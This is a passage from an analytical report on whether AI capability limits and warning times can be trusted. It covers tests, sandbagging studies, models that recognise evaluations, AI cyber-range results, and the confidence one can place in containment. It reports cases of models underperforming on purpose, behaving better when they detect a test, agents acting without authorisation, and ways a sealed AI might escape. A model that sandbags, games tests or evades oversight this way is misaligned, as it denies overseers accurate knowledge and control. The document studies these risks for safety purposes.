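New York's deadline is shorter than California's for most incidents, but California's is shorter when lives are in immediate danger. The European deadlines depend on what kind of harm occurred.

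In all three places, the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. A company that took three weeks to notice a fault and reported it the next day would meet every deadline in the table. It could also report on time while the harm continued, or stop the harm within a minute and report it two weeks later. If companies comply, the deadlines limit how long officials wait to hear about a known problem, but not how long a company takes to notice the problem or stop the harm.

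The reports could still help people estimate response times. If each one listed when the incident began, when the company noticed it and when it stopped, regulators could build the kind of record that exists for trading.

### Why the record gives no upper bound

The record of response times contains only events that somebody noticed, so a developer can't get a reliable upper bound by adding a margin to the longest one. Suppose ten faults occur in a year. People notice eight of them within a month, and the other two are still undetected when the year ends. The record then shows eight faults and a longest delay of one month, and it omits the two faults that would disprove a one-month bound.

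In the trading cases and the Claude faults, nothing was trying to avoid detection. Knight's systems reported the error 97 times, and Claude's stray characters were plainly visible. An agent with a new ability and a reason to hide it might leave much less evidence, so people could take longer to notice than in any earlier case.

People also reacted mainly to damage that had already begun, and even a fast response is too late if it starts only after serious harm. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market's opening, which might have been enough if someone had read the emails.

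A long run of fast responses may not be strong evidence that the next one will be fast. If one incident in fifty took more than an hour to handle, a company would still have about a 55% chance of handling thirty in a row within an hour each. The one slow response matters more than the forty-nine fast ones if the harm would be irreparable.

### How responses could get faster

Famous cases probably also make people look slower than they usually are, because regulators don't write reports about a faulty program that somebody at a broker stops after ten seconds. Several of the delays were avoidable. Knight could have connected its limit to its order system, and Anthropic said after the 2025 faults that it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

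Automation saves the most time when people decide in advance. The exchanges had already agreed on what size of fall should stop trading, so a computer could detect the fall and act on it within a second. An AI developer can similarly decide beforehand which warnings will automatically pause a model.

AI can also do much of the noticing, since a monitoring model can read far more of an agent's activity than people can. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, though it made this judgment afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The agents were working in its research systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its dates from the company's own presentation, dates the start of their unauthorised activity there to 8 May and the first countermeasures to 57 days later.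 Those countermeasures did not end the activity. If OpenAI is right about its guardrails, it already had a faster way of noticing but was not using it where the agents were working.

Stock exchanges have an easier task than AI developers because a 7% fall in a share index is simple to measure and hard to hide, and because traders tolerate a 15-minute halt that turns out to be unnecessary. No comparable measure exists for an agent's dangerous abilities, so an automatic response to a capability gain can only be as fast as the tests and monitors that detect it.

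## Whether tests can show what a system cannot do

Tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, though developers may use them for both. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. To show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool and kind of extra training that might lead to a success, and they can try only some of them.

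A pass can also mislead, because it shows only that the model can do what the test measured. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. A safety plan that relies on the model being weak is more at risk from the opposite mistake, in which a test understates what the model can do.

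### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and further training, to bring out what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a new model. METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's skill. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks whether the model cheated or ran out of budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

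Many researchers test older models or say little about how they tested them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimated that the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model of the time on Epoch's index, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They estimated most of the test dates, and the gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that reported a date. Only about a fifth of the articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any tests, so their study does not show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a current model.

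Cost also limits elicitation. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. An automated test that allowed no help might have recorded a failure. The experiment cost about $1,000, and an earlier one, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000. Spending that much on each of several hundred test tasks would be impractical.

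Kapoor and colleagues also point out that most tests measure average performance, while a warning of danger should be based on the best performance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts. Testers who make ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing a success, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one.

### Tools added after release

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a very small language model to look for nine weaknesses planted in a program. With a full set of supporting software, it found all nine. The researchers then removed the parts they had written by hand, including rules for spotting suspicious code and a collection of ready-made attacks. The model no longer triggered any of the weaknesses, although it pointed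 to the right line of code for two.

The handmade parts supplied most of the skill, so this is not quite a case of hidden ability. But an attacker would use the whole system, so a test of the model alone would have badly underestimated what someone could do with it.

Riegler and colleagues also describe a study called AgentFlow, which compared publicly available software for running agents. With the same model, success on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the software. AgentFlow also improved such software automatically. Using a model that anyone can download, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, two of them critical. The search took a week on 192 chips but needed no new model.

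A developer that still controls its model can repeat its tests when better tools appear. If it has published the weights, other people can build tools that the developer never sees, and it cannot withdraw the model if one of those tools makes the model dangerous.

### Tasks that are too easy

A test cannot locate a model's limit unless it includes tasks that the model fails. METR's original software tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and in January 2026 METR increased the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31. But when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A result above 16 hours therefore shows that a model is very capable, but gives little idea of where its abilities end.

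When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate also depends more on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

Cotra gives examples of agents doing better than their measured horizons suggested. By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the tasks were unusually well specified, but anyone who had treated the measured horizon as an upper bound would have ruled out such projects.

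Harder tests require a lot of human work because METR needs to know how long people take to complete the tasks. Timing three experts on each of 30 tasks that take 100 hours would require 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. The open-ended tasks that METR added in November are also hard to score because a computer often cannot check the answers.

### Deliberate underperformance

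A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models multiplication problems and a document describing the consequences of their scores. According to one version, a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's knowledge of arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the problems correctly when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% when a high score would have this consequence.

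The experiment shows that a model can score low on questions it is able to answer correctly. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was far less capable than today's models. Because the researchers gave the model a motive to sandbag, the experiment does not measure how often models do so in ordinary tests.

Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

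The method depends on models having little control over their written reasoning. In April 2026 METR reported that a little extra training raised four models' average score for following instructions about their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8%. The score is still low, so written reasoning remains useful evidence, but training can clearly increase models' control over it.

AI auditors can also read records of what a model did. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which auditors detected 71–81% of sandbagging cases, all of them artificial, and raised about three false alarms for every two correct detections. A detector that misses 19–29% of artificial cases gives little assurance that a model is not sandbagging, especially if real sandbagging is subtler.

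### Models that recognise a test

To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. In a study METR published on 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability evaluations, which examine what it can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a *honeypot*, a planted opportunity to misbehave.

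A model with this skill could behave well in alignment tests and work normally in capability tests, so its developers would see a capable, well-behaved system. To hide a dangerous ability, a model would instead have to tell tests of that ability from harmless tasks. The study does not directly measure whether models can do this, but fake-looking surroundings could let a model recognize either kind of test.

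*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illicit shortcut much less often when it was told that it was in a test. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

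peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its low rate of cheating in honeypots may partly reflect how easily it recognises them. The experiment concerns what the model chose to do, but the same skill could help a model decide when to hide an ability.

Models sometimes misbehave even when they recognise a test. In Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney*, researchers placed honeypots in four codebases that people use and gave models goals that conflicted with their task, such as promoting mechanical pencils. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, but some schemed anyway. Misbehaviour in a recognisable test is therefore still informative, but good behaviour there is weak evidence of how the model acts elsewhere.

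### What a tester can perceive

These experiments leave open whether a sufficiently thorough test could establish a limit. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt it. His theory describes each model or tester by its *partition*, the way it divides possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. If P(*s*) is what an agent perceives when it receives input *s*, then two inputs *s* and *t* belong to the same group when

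P(*s*) = P(*t*).

Mahran assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives, so it must reply in the same way to two inputs that it perceives as identical. A tester's verdicts also depend only on what the tester perceives, so the tester must give the same verdict in any two cases that look identical to them.

Suppose there are six cards in slightly different shades of grey, numbered from light to dark on a list that nobody taking part can see. The tester shows a card, and the model has to return a card that looks the same to the tester.

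| | Cards it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Tester | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6 |
| Model A | None |
| Model B | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6 |
| Model C | 1, 2 and 3; 4, 5 and 6 |

Models A and B can both pass every time. When the tester shows card 3, for example, either card 3 or card 4 is a passing reply. Model C cannot tell card 2 from card 3, so it has to return the same card for both. The tester can tell them apart and will reject at least one of the replies.

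A perfect score therefore shows that a model can distinguish at least the tester's three groups. It cannot show whether the model distinguishes all six cards, because the tester can't tell the cards within a group apart. In Mahran's terms, the test establishes a floor on what the model can distinguish but never a ceiling.

Failing a test does not establish an upper limit on a model's abilities either. Model A can treat cards 1, 2 and 3 as if they were identical and return exactly what Model C would have returned. The tester could not tell whether the model was hiding its ability to distinguish the cards or lacked it. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour alone can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

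Better testers help when the imitation is imperfect. Suppose a second tester confuses only cards 2 and 3, and cards 4 and 5. Together the two testers can distinguish all six cards, although neither can do so alone. Another tester with the same eyesight as the first would add nothing. For AI, this suggests choosing graders and monitors that notice different things, rather than adding copies of a good one. A grader who can't tell a workable laboratory procedure from a plausible but useless one will give both the same mark, however hard the testers try to get the model to do its best.

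The theory shows what concealment could achieve, but real models may not be able to achieve as much. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a model has to know how that model would answer every question and never make a mistake. Mahran's results are also about telling things apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient, since a photocopier could return the right card every time without understanding anything.

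Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can show that a model lacks an ability only if we assume the model is cooperating. Testers can look for evidence of cooperation in other ways. Mahran cites findings that further training recovered abilities that researchers had deliberately locked, and that adding random noise to a model's weights exposed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests sandbagging. He predicts a smaller improvement on tasks that need more layers of processing, so the method may work worst for the most difficult abilities.

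### How far the limits moved in 2026

Hacking tests show how quickly a limit can become out of date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on the Institute's small, weakly defended network. According to Riegler and colleagues, the attack had 32 steps and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

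On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the hardest network without human help in every run that finished, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, so both Astra models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

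The models had some advantages, because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended. The result shows that a hardened network with no planted flaw was not enough to stop them, but it does not establish that they could break into a well-defended company, where staff might notice the attack and respond. It would have been wrong to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as a limit on what the next models could do.

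The institute said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI had tightened security in August because it could not rule out that level for Astra, so in this case acting on doubt was better than waiting for a clear demonstration.

One ability can also improve faster than a system's overall capability. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding those flaws. Mythos was roughly on trend on Epoch's general index, so a developer who used its overall capability to estimate its skill at exploiting flaws could have underestimated that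 skill by about seven months of progress.

### A better argument from inability

Some claims about a model's limits are still useful. There is little reason to worry that a model that can barely write a working program will take over a company network on its own. A developer can make such a claim much stronger by identifying a task the harm requires, trying hard to get the model to do it, and showing that the model fails by a wide margin.

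Suppose an attack requires 20 steps in order. The developer removes the model's tendency to refuse, trains it on similar attacks, gives it the best available tools and makes 200 attempts. The best attempt reaches step 6. If the developer has good reason to think that better tools would at most double the number of steps, the model would reach step 12 at most, eight steps short of completing the attack. If the best attempt had reached step 11, doubling would be enough to complete the attack, and the developer could not rely on the failures as evidence that the model is incapable of it.

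Each part of the argument can be wrong. The agent might avoid the named task, for example by stealing a key instead of breaking a cipher. The model might have sandbagged, or somebody might build a tool that triples the number of steps. Testers also have to measure the margin again for the next model. But the argument at least shows what testers would have to check, whereas "the model failed our tests" leaves these assumptions unstated.

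In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against Claude Opus 4 helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could clearly rule out this need for every earlier model, but not for Opus 4. A rule that does not require proof of danger before safeguards are applied makes weak tests less harmful, because an inconclusive result leads to more protection, though it can also impose safeguards on a model that does not need them.

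### METR's judgement of the risk at Anthropic

Experts still rely heavily on limited capability when judging today's models. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training.

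METR's reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

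METR's judgement is an estimate that may well be correct, but a safety plan based on it would depend on an upper bound on what the models can do. If the models are more capable than METR believed, the case for low risk would have to rest on safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found much less convincing. The upper bound is also becoming harder to check, since Kinniment and colleagues at METR warned a month later that the abilities involved in AI research were getting harder to measure.

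## How much confidence an argument for a limit can give

METR's argument that Anthropic's models could not yet do great harm may contain a mistake that nobody has found. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) gave a formula for how much that possibility should add to an estimate of risk. They were writing about particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any claim that a disaster is very unlikely.

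### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability also has to cover the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1% chance of disaster, then

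P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. More precise calculations could cut the report's figure to one in a trillion and the total would hardly move. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), once spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. As *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out, the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

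Serious flaws are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that the top journals receive. The true rate of flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. These rates make it hard for a plan to keep the risk below 1 in 71,000, the figure from the start of this report. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 710, or about 0.14%.

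Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was lower than the original, so the gap had not concealed a danger, but nobody knew that during those five years.

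An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. A theory can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his time did not include radioactive heating. A model can leave out something that the theory covers. Calculations can contain mistakes, such as the one that lost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 95% and the calculations 99.9%, the whole argument has about a 94% chance of being sound.

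The correction matters most for very small risks, since adding one in 100,000 to a risk of 10% changes almost nothing. It also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of an AI disaster at 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk in that case would be 30%, the overall risk is about 93%.

One in a thousand is an optimistic guess at the chance that an argument about AI is flawed, since three conjectures that experts had trusted were disproved in a single month of 2026. Suppose a developer argues that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 0.5%, or fifty times the developer's figure.

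### What a clean record can prove

A developer might appeal to experience instead. Suppose that in 4,000 days nobody has seen an AI system make a dangerous jump in capability within a single day. That is about 11 years, or roughly the time since Yudkowsky described the Omni Test. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. After *n* days without a jump, the chance of at least one in the next *m* days is

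*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

For the next day this gives 1 ÷ 4,002, or about 1 in 4,000. For the next year it gives 365 ÷ 4,366, or about 8%.

A record of 4,000 clear days is compatible with a small daily risk, so the estimate can be this high even for something that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 4,000 a day, 4,000 clear days in a row would still occur about 37% of the time. People would need a clear record of about 71,000 years to bring the estimate for the next year down to 1 in 71,000.

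Laplace's rule assumes that the daily chance of a jump never changes, that what happens on one day does not affect another, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The last assumption is more a convention than a fact. Statisticians often use an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Using it would roughly halve the figure for the next year, to about 4%.

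The assumption of a constant chance is the hardest to defend, because AI systems in 2026 have little in common with those of 2016. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. If only the 300 or so days since then resemble the present, the rule gives a 365 ÷ 666, or about 55%, chance of a jump in the next year. The figure mainly reflects that 300 days is too short a record to rule out much, so it is no reason to expect a jump.

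Knowing how AI improves can lower the figure again. The largest training runs take months, so someone who knows this should go well below 8% for jumps from training, but not for jumps from new tools. This knowledge can't replace the record, though, because people who reasoned from trends and mechanisms have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress.

A clean record is weaker evidence still if the event would have left nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this problem in the safety argument for the RHIC, which relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions between particles. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. The problem does not affect the record of smaller jumps in AI, because people would have lived to report them.

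### Two bounds from nuclear physics

Physicists have twice had to predict the limits of a new and dangerous technology under time pressure. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very improbable. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. They tested the first bomb in July 1945.

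The following year Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the case against ignition in a secret report. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". If this ratio stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

They did not know the rate of fusion, so they exaggerated it. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, although some would release less. Even then, the safety factor never fell below 1.6, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 forum post that works through the report. According to the post, the true chance of fusion is probably at most half of what they assumed. Halving the energy gained would raise the lowest safety factor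 to 3.2.

They also had a second argument. The factor of 1.6 applied only at billions of degrees, and a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The first bomb released only about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* posted in 2020, Bethe argued that nuclear reactions would be less frequent near an atomic bomb than in ordinary stars, because the centres of those stars are much hotter than the material around the bomb.

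The bound held when the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the air did not ignite. By then, experimenters at Oak Ridge had measured the fusion of nitrogen and found it less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The analysis was still incomplete. Wiescher and Langanke note that it did not consider how neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and nuclear tests roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere in the 1960s. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some way they had not thought of.

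People still argue over the episode in debates about AI. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, has cited it as a case of scientists going ahead despite fearing a catastrophe. The forum post replies that physicists had ruled out the danger before the test. Zhao overstates how worried they were, but the post relies heavily on a report written a year after the test. In July 1945 the physicists had good theoretical reasons for confidence but no measurements of the reaction they feared most.

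The second prediction failed badly. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of these weapons, its designers expected 6 megatons and thought the yield would be between 4 and 8. It was 15. The designers then revised their predictions for the rest of the series:

| Test | Original range (megatons) | Range after Bravo | Actual yield |
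|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4 to 8 | | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5 to 7 | 1.5 to 15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33 to 2.5 | 0.33 to 4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1 to 6 | 1 to 18 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | | 7.5 to 15 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 5 | 1.69 |

Four of the five devices with an original range had yields outside it, three above and one below. The wider ranges contained every yield except Koon's, but a range of 1 to 18 megatons is too wide to be much help in deciding how far away to put the ships.

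The planners did not start evacuating Marshall Islanders from the nearby atolls until two days after the Bravo test, when fallout had already covered the atolls. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives an estimate of 665 islanders overexposed to radiation. One of the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat died.

Most accounts blame a reaction that the designers left out. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly treated the more common one, lithium-7, as inert, although it could produce extra fuel for the explosion. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a flawed model. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the explanation false. Calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where both work, showed that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore, the other American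 weapons laboratory, got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully known.

The prediction was therefore wrong by a factor of 2.5. Experts still cannot say why 70 years later, so someone who refused to doubt the 8-megaton limit until a critic identified the mistake would still be waiting for an explanation.

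The two analyses differ mainly in how the physicists treated what they did not know. Bravo's designers made a best estimate for a new kind of device and put a range around it. For each uncertain number, Teller and his colleagues chose a value that made ignition more likely, and they still found a margin of safety. A similar approach to Bravo would have been to calculate how much energy the bomb could release if all of its fuel reacted. The result would have been too high to be a good prediction, but a safer basis for deciding whom to evacuate.

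Testers who argue that an AI agent is too weak to do harm can use this method by settling every doubtful point in the agent's favour. They will find it harder than the physicists did, who had a short list of possible reactions and well-tested laws for how hot gas loses energy. Unlike nitrogen, an agent may also look for another way to reach its goal when the first one fails.

### Would this reasoning forbid everything?

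Even if a tiny chance of a flawed argument is enough to stop a particle accelerator, Ord and colleagues argue that it is not enough to stop everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. But nobody knows of any way it could cause a catastrophe, so they reason that not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. An agent that can break into computer networks is different, because people can describe how it might do great harm.

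Independent arguments can also reduce the doubt a great deal. The LHC's safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth:

- Several physical theories predict that such a black hole would decay at once.
- If it did not decay, it would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, which known physics suggests it could not.
- If it could do that too, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

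If each of the three arguments had a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, all three would be flawed in only one case in a million. A weakness shared by all three would remove most of the benefit of having several arguments, as it would with layers of barriers. A second argument therefore helps most when different people make it, from different evidence.

Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC's report should not settle the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion were at risk, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the report had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for such a figure. With less at stake, as with a house fire, an extra one in a million chance would not be worth anyone's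 time.

They also applied the argument to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. If the method would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the average of the two views, weighted by their probabilities, is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Their mistaken account of Castle Bravo is a small example of the problem they describe, but it doesn't affect the formula.

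Caution has costs too, and the same arithmetic can show when it is not worthwhile. Suppose that a second, independent check of a safety argument would cut the risk of human extinction to a tenth, but would delay an AI system's benefits. Take the earlier assumption that a year's delay leads to 30 million deaths, with 8 billion people alive:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed | Expected deaths the check prevents | Longest delay worth accepting |
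|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 72,000 | 21 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 7.2 million | 88 days |

The formula favours waiting less than a day before going ahead if the argument is strong, and almost three months if it is weak. Counting future generations or lowering the estimate of AI's benefits would lengthen both delays.

Some critics compare worries about AI to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins every dispute by claiming that the stakes are enormous, however improbable the danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the comparison hardly applies, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also defends relying on rough expert estimates, since doing nothing is itself a choice and people have to judge it by the same poor evidence. This is a good answer for someone who accepts the experts' figures, but a critic who thinks the true chance is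 one in a billion first needs to be persuaded about the chance of a flaw in their own reasoning.

### Confidence in a sealed AI

An argument that an agent's power is limited is probably strongest for an AI on an isolated computer with almost no way to communicate. Yudkowsky has asked how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that such a system was contained. He wondered whether the answer was closer to 20% or 80%, and left the question open.

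Suppose the designers know of ten ways in which the AI might affect the outside world, such as radio signals from its circuits, and are 98% sure of having blocked each one. If these chances are independent, they can be about 82% sure of having blocked all ten. If there is also a 10% chance of a route that nobody has thought of, their confidence drops to about 74%. Better engineering could make it almost certain that the known routes are blocked, but the designers' overall confidence could not exceed 90% unless somebody found a reason to think an unknown route less likely.

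There are reasons to be more than 80% confident in some arguments for a limit. Physicists understand ordinary matter very well, and an AI that can output only "yes" or "no" has little scope for persuading anyone. Designers could also invite experts to try to break the AI's containment. If 100 teams tried and failed, Laplace's rule would give the next team about a 1% chance of success. But the rule assumes that the next attempt is like the earlier ones, and an attempt by an AI far more capable than the teams would not be. So 80% looks too pessimistic for a system about as capable as the people testing it, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify much more than 80% for a system that far exceeds them.

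The risk is four times higher with 20% confidence in the seal than with 80%. If the AI had a 5% chance of doing irreparable harm once it got out, the risk would be 4% at 20% confidence and 1% at 80%. Keeping the risk below 1 in 71,000 would require about 99.97% confidence. The seal is worth having at either of Yudkowsky's figures, but designers who need a risk that low would have to get most of the reduction by making the AI much less likely to do harm if it got out.

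## Designs that do not need the limits, and what they cost

Even a very good seal may leave too much risk, so designers also have to consider what an agent would do with a new ability. Researchers have proposed several designs that should stay safe after a sudden capability gain. These designs reduce the need for a bound on warning time or maximum power, but they depend on other assumptions and usually make the agent less useful.

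### Automatic pausing

Yudkowsky does not describe in detail how a system would pause itself after an unapproved capability gain, but it would need roughly these steps:

1. The developer tests the system and records which abilities it has and may use.
2. The system repeats the tests after every change to its model, tools or permissions, before it goes back to work.
3. If a result exceeds the record by a set margin, the system saves its state and stops.
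4. People examine the new ability and decide whether to allow it.
5. They update the record and restart the system, or they remove the ability first.

The pause removes the need for a long warning time, but the second step is itself a capability test and can miss abilities.

However, detecting a change in a model's ability is easier than finding its maximum, because testers can run the same test twice without having to bring out everything the model can do. Suppose poor prompts bring out only half of a model's ability, so that it solves 20% of a set of tasks when it could solve 40%. If its real ability rises to 60%, the same prompts produce a score of 30%. Both scores are too low, but the rise is obvious. The comparison fails if the model improves at something the tests leave out, or deliberately keeps its score at 20%.

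The system also has to compare each result with the approved record, not the previous result. If an ability grows by 4% between tests and a pause requires a 5% rise, comparing each result with the last would never trigger a pause, even though the ability would more than double over twenty tests. Comparing with the record would trigger one at the second test.

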